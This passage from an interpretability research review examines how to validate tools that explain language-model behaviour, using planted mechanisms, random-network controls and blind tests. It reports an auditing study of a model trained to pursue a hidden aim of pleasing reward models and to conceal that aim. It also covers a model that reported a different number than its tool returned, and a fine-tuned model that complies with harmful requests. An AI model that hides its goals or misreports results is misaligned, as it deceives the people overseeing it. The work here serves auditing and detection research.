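They also started from the other end, with two algorithms for XOR:

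```
(A and not B) or (B and not A)
(A or B) and not (A and B)
```

For each algorithm, the researchers searched for neurons that could stand for its intermediate steps. They tested candidates with the interchange intervention, the paired swap that InterpBench uses in training. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

If thousands of explanations pass a test, two methods each finding one that passes is weak evidence for either explanation. Finding the same one is stronger evidence, but a shared bias, such as towards small circuits, could lead both methods to it. Disagreement is also harder to interpret, because two circuits that overlap by 0.23 may both reproduce the model's behaviour well.

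Nobody knows how serious this problem is in language models. In the small networks, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. But the number fell when the same network had to learn up to four tasks at once, and language models learn many more. Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict or control a model. For those who want one, they suggest requiring an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. This is close to Wimsatt's idea, and it helps only if each criterion rules out explanations that the others allow.

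### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

Methods can also agree on a mechanism that does not exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The researchers used a standard analysis but deliberately did not correct for the many statistical tests they ran, so they found regions whose activity seemed to reflect the people's emotions.

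The paper collects similar results from interpretability, where researchers have obtained plausible findings from networks with random weights using sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and several other kinds of method. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple classifier used the activations of an untrained language model, BERT with random weights, on 300 sentences from film reviews. It distinguished positive from negative reviews better than chance.

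Random weights scramble the input but don't erase it, so a word like "terrible" still leaves a pattern that a classifier can learn. Two methods that both pick up information from the input would therefore agree even about a random network, so their agreement would not be evidence of what training had produced.

The remedy is to run the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of 99 random copies. When the paper applied a test of this kind to classifiers, some findings disappeared and others became much weaker. Other controls are narrower. For example, randomising only one block of layers can show whether a finding depends on what that block learned.

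*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test a low bar. Passing it shows that a finding depends on training, but several incompatible explanations of the same trained network could all pass.

### Calibrating agreement before relying on it

How often two tools agree on natural mechanisms is not enough to show how much their agreement is worth. From the earlier formulas,

```
share of questions on which the tools agree = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − r)
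```

Two tools agree 79% of the time if each is right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. They also agree about 79% of the time if each is right 88% of the time and their errors are independent. When the tools agree, their shared answer is right 75% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second. More data on how often they agree cannot show which case holds.

Researchers can use planted mechanisms to measure how often two tools are right when they agree, because the correct answers are known. They then don't have to guess whether the tools' errors are independent. Suppose they ask both tools 200 questions about planted mechanisms, and both are right on 110, both are wrong on 30, and they disagree on 60. When the tools agree, they are right on 110 of 140 questions, or 79% of the time.

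Random networks provide a second way to measure how correlated two tools' errors are, without planting a mechanism. If the question is whether training produced a certain mechanism, the right answer for a random network is always no. Suppose each tool wrongly answers yes in 30% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9% of cases. If both are wrong in 25%, the correlation between their errors is about 0.76, and their agreement on trained networks is suspect.

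It only makes sense to measure agreement on natural mechanisms after that, using the same tools, questions and rule for counting a match. A much lower rate than on planted mechanisms would suggest that the calibration does not carry over. A similar rate would be encouraging but not conclusive, because more shared errors could hide a drop in accuracy. Shared errors are a real risk with narrowly fine-tuned models, where two tools might agree only because both detect traces of the fine-tuning. The planted set should therefore include quirks from several training methods.

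Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, followed part of this order. Their tool estimates whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. It makes variants of each model by changing components that don't matter for the task, then checks whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The score is near 0 if they always are and near 1 if they are not.

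The researchers first wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. They turned the programs into transformers and used the training technique behind InterpBench to make 100 versions of each. Pairs of models with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting program and one duplicate-finding program scored 0.01.

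Sun and Toneva then applied the tool to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Earlier circuit studies had concluded that GPT-2 models of every size examined use one mechanism and Pythia models use another. The tool's scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

Comparing activations and tracing circuits are very different methods whose results appear to agree, but the results are not fully independent. Sun and Toneva made variants of the language models by changing the components that the circuit studies had placed outside the circuit, so an error in those studies could have affected both results. The agreement would be more informative if the components were chosen by a separate method and the comparison were also run on randomly initialised copies of the same models.

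## Blind tests on causes later confirmed by other means

Two tools that read the same activations can share an error, but a record of the model's training data doesn't depend on either tool. Researchers can use such records in a blind test, in which investigators study a behaviour that nobody planted and commit to an explanation before they learn what the record shows about its cause. The order matters because someone who already knows the cause can usually find something in a tool's output that fits it.

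### What an independent source can confirm

| Source | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data records | The model saw examples that could have taught it the behaviour | Whether those examples did teach it |
| Retraining without the suspected examples | The examples caused the behaviour, or part of it | How the network produces the behaviour |
| Controlled behavioural experiments | Which features of a prompt bring the behaviour out | Why the model acquired it, and how the network produces it |

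Training records are the weakest of these ways to confirm a cause, because a large body of text probably contains examples that fit many wrong explanations as well as the right one. A search is more convincing if it also looks for the examples expected under rival explanations and doesn't find them. Retraining needs a control too, since removing any large set of examples may change a model.

These sources mostly show why a behaviour exists, not how the network computes it. When Opus 4.6 reported 491 although its rigged tool had returned 492, it may have stored the answer earlier or solved the problem again. Training data that rewarded correct arithmetic would fit both explanations. A blind test therefore supports a proposed mechanism only indirectly, and only as far as that mechanism points to one cause rather than another.

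### The auditing game of 2025

The best template for the blinding is the game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, which grade answers during training. They first trained it on text that included documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. It also acted on the five left out of this training, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just a list of habits.

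Four teams looked for worrying behaviour in a model, and for its cause, without knowing the model's aim or how it was trained. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the aim.

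The game showed that a blind audit is practical and that skilled people with full access can pass one. It did not show how much the interpretability tools contributed, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested the contributions of tools and data separately by giving an automated auditor different combinations of them. With a natural-language autoencoder, the auditor could find the aim without any training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help. The auditor did very well when it could search only the early training text, where it found the invented documents almost immediately. It did worse when it could also search the later training data, because it spent most of its time on that data.

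The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the published game. But some knowledge of the answer still influenced the test. The researchers trained their autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model biases. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed specific biases but not the aim behind them. Someone auditing a natural behaviour would not know which layer to choose.

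The aim was also planted, so both versions of the game give only limited evidence about natural behaviour. The invented documents gave the model a concept that linked its odd habits, and the tool succeeded by identifying that concept. A natural behaviour may have no such concept behind it.

### Four natural cases

The closest published cases on natural behaviour are four investigations by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The best known concerns early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The problem came up in Anthropic's pre-release audit of the model.

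For a prompt that had produced a Russian reply, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian before the first plausible cue in the text, the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model wrote in it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

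The model seemed to focus excessively on the possibility that the user's first language was not English. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the fine-tuning data, where some prompts had been translated into English but their replies had not. Such pairs would teach a model to guess a user's native language from faint cues and answer in it. They later found training data that matched this description.

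The team rightly formed its hypothesis about the cause before finding the data, but it also ran the search and judged the match itself. Nobody sealed the hypothesis beforehand, and the paper doesn't report retraining the model without the faulty pairs. The search confirmed that the pairs existed, and they are a very plausible cause because they would teach exactly this behaviour. But they don't confirm the mechanism inferred with the tool, since a model could learn from the same pairs to answer certain wordings in Russian without representing anything about the user.

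The other three cases are further from a blind test.

| Behaviour | What the researchers knew or suspected before using the tool | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting 491 when a tool returned 492 | They had rigged the tool, but reported no earlier hypothesis about the cause | An attribution graph |
| Planning a rhyme before writing the line | Earlier work had found such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Steering the model towards another rhyme, which worked about half the time |
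| Repeating a wrong answer after working out the right one | They already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers | Training data to which they traced the behaviour |

The attribution graph for the arithmetic case suggested that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the problem, and that this stored answer outweighed the tool's result. But the graph comes from another interpretability method, so the agreement between methods doesn't independently confirm the mechanism.

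### Guessing the causes without the tool

Karvonen and colleagues, whose main experiment found no uplift from such tools, tested whether these four causes could be guessed without the autoencoder. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked each model ten times for its top five hypotheses. Both models' training data ended before the autoencoder paper came out, so neither had been trained on it. The table shows how many times out of ten the reported cause was the first guess, or among the first three.

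| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Misreported tool result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Both models named every cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. These results may somewhat overstate their ability. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so their wording may have contained hints. The result about rhymes was also public for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Opus 4.5's training data may have included it, which could explain why Opus 4.5 guessed that cause first more often than Opus 4.1 did.

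The four cases provide only limited evidence for the tool, because people could often guess the causes without it. Averaged over both models, the chance of naming the cause within three guesses without the tool was 80% for the language switch, 90% for the rhyme and 100% for the other two. The chance of getting all four right was therefore about 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Even if a tool were certain to succeed on all four, its success would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.72 ≈ 1.4. If only the first guess counts, the chance of getting all four right without the tool falls to about 22%, and the ratio rises to 4.6. The strength of the evidence thus depends heavily on the number of guesses allowed, which nobody had fixed in advance. A blind test needs a no-tool baseline that allows the same number of guesses.

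Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their tool mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that hypotheses are scarce. They expect a leading model could produce a roughly correct one for almost any odd behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses, so the harder task is to tell which guess is right. But a tool that moved the right hypothesis from fiftieth place to first would still save a lot of checking. Researchers can measure this by asking for ranked hypotheses and comparing the correct one's rank with and without the tool.

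### When the investigator has read the answer

Language models now do much of the investigating, and they may have been trained on the published answer to a test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent, built on Opus 4.1, that runs experiments on the components of a circuit to work out what each one does. Its results on six published circuits looked competitive with those of human experts. But Opus 4.1 could also list the indirect-object circuit's attention heads and their roles without running any experiments.

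This was easy to miss because the agent's analysis never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still contained mistakes. On another task, where a model tracks which box holds which object, Opus 4.1 did not report knowing the published circuit but still guessed a similar algorithm.

To find out whether the agent was using its experiments at all, the researchers corrupted the results before the agent saw them:

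```
result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result
```

An agent that relied only on memory would be equally accurate at every value of α. This agent's accuracy barely changed until α reached about 0.7 and then fell sharply, so memory alone can't explain its success. At lower values, it is unclear whether the agent relied on memory or recognised the real pattern despite the noise.

Published answers can also be wrong. One attention head in Pythia-160M was known as a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head correctly could lose marks. A blind test therefore needs answers that are unpublished and independently checked.

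### Tests on models with open training data

Outsiders can check an explanation against training records only if the developer has released them, and most developers of open models release just the weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a family of models released with their training data and code. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a system that searches all of this data, trillions of tokens, for passages that match a model's output word for word.

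Such a search can support or weaken an explanation. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied word-for-word matching to moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B. The matches were mostly in the reasoning around a judgement rather than in the judgement itself, which is evidence against the simple idea that the model repeats memorised verdicts. However, word-for-word matching would miss a verdict the model had learned from many differently worded texts.

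The nearest thing to a full test is the work of Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, who traced a natural behaviour in OLMo 2 7B to part of its training data and then retrained the model. The behaviour appeared after the DPO stage of training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The model began to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri had not been looking for this behaviour. They found it by comparing changes in the model's answers with its training pairs:

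```
behaviour vector = average activation over the new answer − average activation over the old answer
pair vector      = average activation over the preferred response − average activation over the rejected response
```

Xiao and Aranguri computed both vectors with the model from before this training stage. If the vectors point in similar directions, the pair probably pushed the model towards the new behaviour. They ranked all 378,341 pairs in this way. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response was typically a harmful answer and the rejected one a refusal. They then removed these pairs, or swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and trained again. As baselines, they chose pairs at random or used a language model's ratings of how toxic the responses were. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on 120 test prompts, which was 7.63% with the original data.

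| Change to the training data | Pairs chosen by activations | Pairs chosen by toxicity rating | Pairs chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 pairs | 5.13 | 3.48 | 6.78 |
| Remove 30,000 pairs | 2.86 | 3.61 | 6.67 |
| Swap 30,000 pairs | 1.66 | 3.73 | 4.96 |

Retraining confirms that the faulty pairs caused much of the behaviour, which a search of the records could not have done. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate by about a third, so finding the right pairs explains only part of the fall to 1.66%. The toxicity ratings, which need no access to activations, achieved most of the reduction and did better than the activations when only 3,000 pairs were removed. The tool's advantage over a careful reader of the data was therefore modest, and it depended on how many pairs the researchers changed.

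This test wasn't blind, because the same people found the behaviour, proposed the cause and ran the check, and they used the training data from the start. The retraining also doesn't explain why a word limit makes a difference. In another experiment, Xiao and Aranguri added the average behaviour vector to the activations of the earlier model, which had refused the requests. Harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% when the formatting instruction was present, but hardly at all when it was absent. The vector seems to capture something specific to the combination of a harmful request and a formatting instruction, but it doesn't show how the network detects that combination.

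### Two precedents from biology

Biologists have run blind tests of protein structure prediction every two years since 1994, in a competition called CASP. Laboratories supply proteins whose structures they have determined, or soon will, but have not yet published. Competitors receive only each protein's amino acid sequence and must submit a predicted structure by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the prediction with the laboratory's result. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 far outperformed its rivals in 2020, and the result was convincing partly because nobody could have looked up the answers. CASP laboratories directly measure what competitors predict, an advantage that interpretability lacks.

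*Wisdom of Crowds for Robust Gene Network Inference* (Marbach et al., 2012) describes the DREAM5 challenge, which addresses transfer more directly because it tested the same methods on simulated and real systems. Competitors received measurements of gene activity, with the gene names removed, and had to work out which genes regulate which. The overall winner, GENIE3, had an AUROC of about 0.82 on the simulated network, 0.62 on the bacterium *E. coli* and 0.52 on yeast, barely better than guessing. Accuracy on the simulated network was therefore a poor guide to accuracy on yeast. Part of the drop may come from the answer keys, because biologists do not know all the real links and a correct prediction can be counted as an error.

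Marbach and colleagues also combined the competitors' answers into networks and estimated that about half of the predicted links were right. They then tested 53 of the previously unknown links in *E. coli* in the laboratory, and the experiments supported 23 of them (43%). No interpretability study has yet stated an expected accuracy and then checked it on new cases in naturally trained models.

### A protocol for a blind test

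A test on a model such as OLMo 2 could combine these designs.

1. *Choose behaviours at random.* Organisers who do not use the tool compare the model before and after a training stage on thousands of ordinary prompts. They list every clear change in behaviour and draw 40 from the list by lot, however easy or hard they look.
2. *Seal the answers.* The organisers search the training data for causes and retrain the model without the suspected examples. They count a cause as confirmed if the behaviour becomes at most half as frequent as in a control model retrained without the same number of random examples. They deposit the answers with a third party, together with a description of what would count as a match.
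3. *Assign the teams.* Each behaviour goes to one team with the tool and one without it, and the teams swap roles halfway through. All teams get the same transcripts, the same time and the same number of test prompts, but no training data. Any language model that takes part first guesses the causes from a bare description, which reveals how much it can recall or infer without investigating.
4. *Commit to an account.* Each team submits up to three possible causes in order, with a probability for each. It also describes the mechanism it proposes and predicts the result of a new intervention, because the sealed cause can't confirm the mechanism.
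5. *Score the accounts.* Judges who don't know which teams had the tool compare each account with the sealed cause and with the causes of several other behaviours. An account counts as a match only if it fits its own behaviour's cause best, so that vague accounts gain nothing. A correct first choice earns one point. A wrong first choice or no answer earns none.
6. *Repeat the test on planted behaviours* in the same model, with the same teams and rules. This shows whether the tool's uplift is similar on planted and natural behaviours.

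Suppose the organisers confirm a cause for 30 of the 40 behaviours. The teams with the tool give the right cause for 15 of these, a wrong cause for 9 and no answer for 6. Their score is 15 out of 30, or 50%. Leaving out the unanswered cases would raise it to 15 out of 24, or 62.5%, and would favour tools that work only on easy behaviours.

The 10 behaviours without a confirmed cause can't be scored, but they still affect how the result should be reported. Over the full sample, the accuracy of the teams with the tool would be 37.5% (15 out of 40) if they were wrong about all 10, and 62.5% (25 out of 40) if they were right about all 10. The organisers should report both limits to show how much the result depends on the unresolved cases.

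If teams with the tool are right on 15 of the 30 behaviours and teams without it are right on 12, the uplift is 10 percentage points. But if 7 behaviours were solved only with the tool and 4 only without it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 55% of the time even if the tool made no difference. A test of this size is therefore too small to detect a small uplift, though it could reveal a large one.

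## What each test costs and which mechanisms it leaves out

In the blind test sketched above, the organisers cannot confirm a cause for 10 of the 40 behaviours, and these 10 are probably not typical. A behaviour with one clear cause is easier to trace than one with twenty small causes, probably for interpretability tools as well as for people. A natural mechanism can serve as a test case only if someone can confirm it by other means, so the available test cases may be mostly mechanisms that are easy to identify with these tools. Choosing the behaviours at random doesn't solve this, because the hard cases are excluded after the selection.

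An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model has 800 mechanisms of interest, a quarter of them legible. A tool gives correct results for 90% of the legible mechanisms and 60% of the rest. Researchers confirm 60% of the legible mechanisms but 5% of the others.

| | All mechanisms | Tool is right | Confirmed | Tool is right, among confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | 200 | 180 | 120 | 108 |
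| Other | 600 | 360 | 30 | 18 |
| Total | 800 | 540 (67.5%) | 150 | 126 (84%) |

The tool scores 84% on a test set in which four-fifths of the mechanisms are legible, but its true accuracy is 67.5%. A larger test of the same kind would give 84% again, with a narrower margin of error. The gap depends on how many mechanisms are legible and how much worse the tool does on the rest.

### How much present tools leave out

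The best-known estimate of coverage comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", but say the share is difficult to quantify. They call their published cases a biased sample, and even in those cases they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure is one team's impression, as of March 2025, of prompts it chose itself, and it doesn't measure accuracy because a satisfying account can still be wrong.

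When a tool finds no sign of a mechanism, it is often unclear whether the model lacks the mechanism or the tool missed it. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that the model had planned its rhyme in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the tool may have lacked a feature for the planned word. Anyone who excludes those poems as uninformative will overestimate how well the tool works.

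Ameisen and colleagues show with several examples that the failures also follow a pattern. After the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to it, which is the interesting part of the computation. Kamath and colleagues' later work on attention patterns addresses this gap. In another example, the model refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled letters. Almost every node over the scrambled text was an *error node*, representing computation that the transcoder failed to reproduce, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. Graphs also normally omit inactive features, although a model may give a wrong answer because something switched off its "can't answer" features.

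Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. *Completeness* is the share of the input to important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The *replacement score* counts only influence that can be traced from the prompt to the output. If every node gets 80% of its input from known sources, completeness is 0.8, but only 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 of the influence can be traced through three such steps. One of their example graphs scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training transcoders, reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The models and texts differ, so these figures don't establish progress, and neither score measures how often people can understand the graph.

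Sparse autoencoders can look almost complete when they are not. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B. But a few extremely large activations put about 99.89% of the variance along a single direction, which the autoencoders rebuilt almost perfectly. They missed a third of everything else:

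```
unexplained share of all variance ≈ variance outside the main direction × unexplained share of that
0.04%                             ≈ 0.11%                               × 33%
```

The autoencoders failed to explain 12% to 33% of the variance outside the main direction, depending on the model. Their dictionaries were fairly small, and larger ones might explain more. Removing the main direction before training reduced the remaining error by a third in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

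The large activations also distort the choice of features to study. Researchers often pick the features whose removal does the most damage. In the five worst-affected models, roughly 44 to 48 of the top 50 features had no counterpart when Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from a different starting point, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A researcher who selects test cases by importance may therefore be selecting features that another training run would not produce.

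Larger dictionaries help unevenly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that large autoencoders mostly perform poorly on the same texts as small ones. A mechanism that operates mainly on those texts may be missed even as the average score improves.

An autoencoder can explain most of the variance in its data and still miss most of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data made from known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. On real activations, autoencoders with partly random features were nearly as interpretable as trained ones (0.87 against 0.90) and just as useful for editing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Features that are easy to label are therefore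 weak evidence that a tool has found the mechanism.

Some mechanisms may also have no short description. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four ordinary language models, including Llama3-8B, do simple arithmetic. When Llama3-8B completes "226 − 68 =", one neuron favours all answers between 150 and 180, and others respond to different patterns in the numbers. Each neuron contributes a little, and together they make 158 the most probable answer. The researchers needed about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers for each operation, and matched 91% of these neurons to types of rule they had defined beforehand. Removing all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the problems it should affect by an average of only 29 percentage points, from about 95%, because other rules still favoured the right answer.

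People can read most of this mechanism's neurons one at a time, but the full account is a list of thousands of rules. A judge who accepts any correct rule would call addition solved, but one who expects a single algorithm would call it unexplained. The account also does little to explain which sums the model gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues expected to find fewer relevant neurons for these sums, but found more. The neurons' combined support for the right answer was only slightly weaker than on sums the model got right.

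A more recent study suggests that even "addition" may be too broad a unit to count. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several versions of four standard tasks, changing details such as the wording or the number of people in a sentence, then found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit also worked for the other version. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. For addition, both circuits worked in 3 of 5 pairs. In one case, using questions about which object is in which box, a circuit found on the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 there and 0.27 on the eighth.

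A single circuit can also contain two mechanisms, and the faithfulness score does not distinguish this from a single mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts with the box questions, they obtained one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as the separate circuits. But the addition circuit alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so a researcher who counted the combined circuit as one explained mechanism would be wrong.

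In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that compressing terabytes of weights into an explanation a person can grasp would lose the edge cases, where risks often arise. They cite work on DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months identifying components for one task, and these components did less well when the format changed slightly. The compression argument seems too strong when applied to single behaviours, because a short explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to describe the whole model. The point about edge cases is harder to dismiss, because the scrambled request for malware was an edge case and the graph was nearly useless for it. The mechanisms that tools miss may therefore matter disproportionately for safety.

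### What each kind of evidence needs and reaches

The selection problem affects the four kinds of evidence differently. The table has two rows for predictions because prompt edits and internal interventions have different requirements.

| Evidence | Access needed | Main cost | Done so far | Mechanisms it reaches | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models of rising realism | Weights of a base model, and its training data for the most realistic versions | At least one training run per test model | Yes, on compiled and planted mechanisms | Those that researchers can specify and train into a model | The tool depends on how the mechanism arose, or training damaged the model |
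| Predicting the effects of prompt edits | Replies from the model, and weights for the tool | A few dollars per behaviour, plus running the model | Yes, with no uplift from three tools | Behaviours with a clean cause in the prompt | The tool doesn't help with this question, though it may help with others |
| Predicting the effects of internal interventions | Weights | Training the tool and hours of reading per mechanism | In part, without a proper no-tool baseline | In principle any, if the tool gives a forecast | The account is wrong or leaves out something such as backup components |
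| Agreement between methods | Weights | Two analyses, plus controls on random networks | Yes, but the results are hard to interpret | Any for which both methods give an answer | At least one method is wrong, or each describes a different part |
| Blind tests | Weights, training data and the means to retrain | Up to two retraining runs per behaviour | Only in part | Behaviours that researchers can trace to particular training examples | The tool points to the wrong cause, or the records reveal only one of several causes |

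Prompt-edit tests are the easiest to extend because they need only a behaviour with a clean cause, and the prompts can come from any source. The investigations can also cost less than the main CHIVE runs. Karvonen and colleagues report that an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, ran successful ones at less than a tenth of the cost of Opus. Blind confirmation needs training records, which few developers publish.

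Training one transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B took 17 hours on eight H100 processors, according to *CLT-Forge*, and Lindsey and colleagues used a much larger one, with 30 million features, for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Once the transcoder is trained, the tests mainly take up people's time. Lindsey and colleagues write that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, so 40 behaviours would take 40 to 80 hours before anyone tested the accounts. A team with a fixed budget will tend to finish the easy cases and abandon the slow ones, which skews its results toward easy cases. It could prevent this by setting a time limit for each case and counting every timeout as a failure.

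The properties that make a mechanism easy to study also differ between tests. Editing the prompt easily shows what causes the answer to an addition problem, because changing a number changes the answer, but the computation involves thousands of neurons. A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested could be hard to establish by editing prompts, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, yet appear as a single readable feature. Success on cases selected in two different ways is therefore better evidence for a tool than two successes on cases selected in the same way.

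The behaviours that CHIVE's filters kept were simple for someone editing prompts, but may not have been simple for a tool that reads activations. Their simplicity therefore doesn't make the lack of uplift in CHIVE especially strong evidence against such tools.

Testing predictions about internal interventions has the advantage that it need not leave out hard mechanisms. Researchers can remove any component and measure the result, even if no one can confirm which mechanism it belongs to. But where many components overlap, as in addition, researchers have to alter whole groups of them for the test to be informative.

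### Remedies for selection and their limits

Drawing behaviours at random stops researchers from picking the ones their tool handles well, but the result applies only to the list they draw from. If the list comes from ordinary conversations, it will contain few edge cases. A kind of behaviour that appears in one conversation in a thousand has about an 18% chance of appearing in a random sample of 200 conversations. Researchers can deliberately sample rare behaviours more often and give each a smaller weight in the average, but they have to know which ones to look for.

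They should also count the cases they could not confirm and report both limits, as in the blind test. In the invented example, the tool's accuracy on the full set is between 126/800 (about 16%) and 776/800 (97%). The gap between the limits always equals the share of unconfirmed cases, so only confirming more cases can narrow it.

Evaluations should report how often a tool gives a usable answer separately from its accuracy, because a single accuracy figure would hide the tradeoff between coverage and reliability. Suppose one tool answers only on the 200 legible mechanisms and is right about 90% of them, while another answers on all 800 and is right about 67.5%. The first gives 180 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and the second gives 540 correct and 260 wrong. Someone who will act on each answer without further checks may want the first tool, while someone who can easily test every suggestion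 may prefer the second.

Researchers can also sort the mechanisms by complexity, measure accuracy in each group, and weight the groups by their true sizes. In the example this gives the right answer:

```
0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 60% = 67.5%
```

The corrected estimate is imprecise because the 60% comes from only 30 confirmed cases. The estimate's 95% margin of error is about 13 points, compared with about 6 for the misleading 84%. The correction is valid only if the 30 confirmed cases are typical of the other 570 in their group. If they are easier than the other hard cases, even the corrected figure is too high.

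To sort cases by complexity, researchers need a measure they can use before they know the mechanism. They could count the components needed to reproduce the behaviour, but the count depends on the circuit-finding method. It also helps to separate examples that the model processes differently. Rai and colleagues group examples by which connections seem to matter for each one, then look for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ. If a group has no confirmed natural cases, researchers could plant mechanisms that involve many overlapping components, but these may not resemble natural ones.

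### Tools with a limited range

A tool that works only on legible mechanisms could still be very useful if it reliably flagged mechanisms outside its range. Users could then act on the unflagged answers and investigate the flagged mechanisms another way. On this view, low coverage is acceptable, and the serious problem is a wrong answer that isn't flagged.

The benefit depends on how good the warning is. Suppose the tool in the invented example gives a warning for 10% of legible mechanisms and 95% of the others. That leaves 210 answers without a warning, 180 about legible mechanisms and 30 about others. If the tool's accuracy within each group stays the same, 86% of those 210 answers are right. If the warning covers only 60% of the other mechanisms, 420 answers have no warning and 73% of them are right, which is only slightly better than the tool's 67.5% accuracy without a warning system.

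A limited tool can support the claim that a model contains a certain mechanism, but even with a perfect warning it gives little support to the claim that a model contains nothing dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and a tool can read a quarter of mechanisms and would certainly find the dangerous one if it were among them. Finding nothing then lowers the chance only to about 16%. Lindsey and colleagues think there is a very significant likelihood that their own method would miss an important safety-relevant computation, and that a failure to find problems should therefore change an assessment only modestly.

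Ameisen and colleagues already use their completeness and replacement scores to flag prompts that the method handles badly. Distance within the network might also serve as a warning. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in their replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Predictions about distant layers therefore deserve less trust. For sparse autoencoders, a large reconstruction error could be the warning sign. Engels and colleagues predicted most of the variation in this error with a linear function of the activations, so the failures are systematic. Delisle and Tan's result implies that the error should be measured without the main direction, which would otherwise make nearly every reconstruction look excellent.

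Each of these warnings covers only certain failures. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph takes the model's attention pattern as given, so it could omit the step that matters and still have a high score and too few error nodes to trigger a warning.

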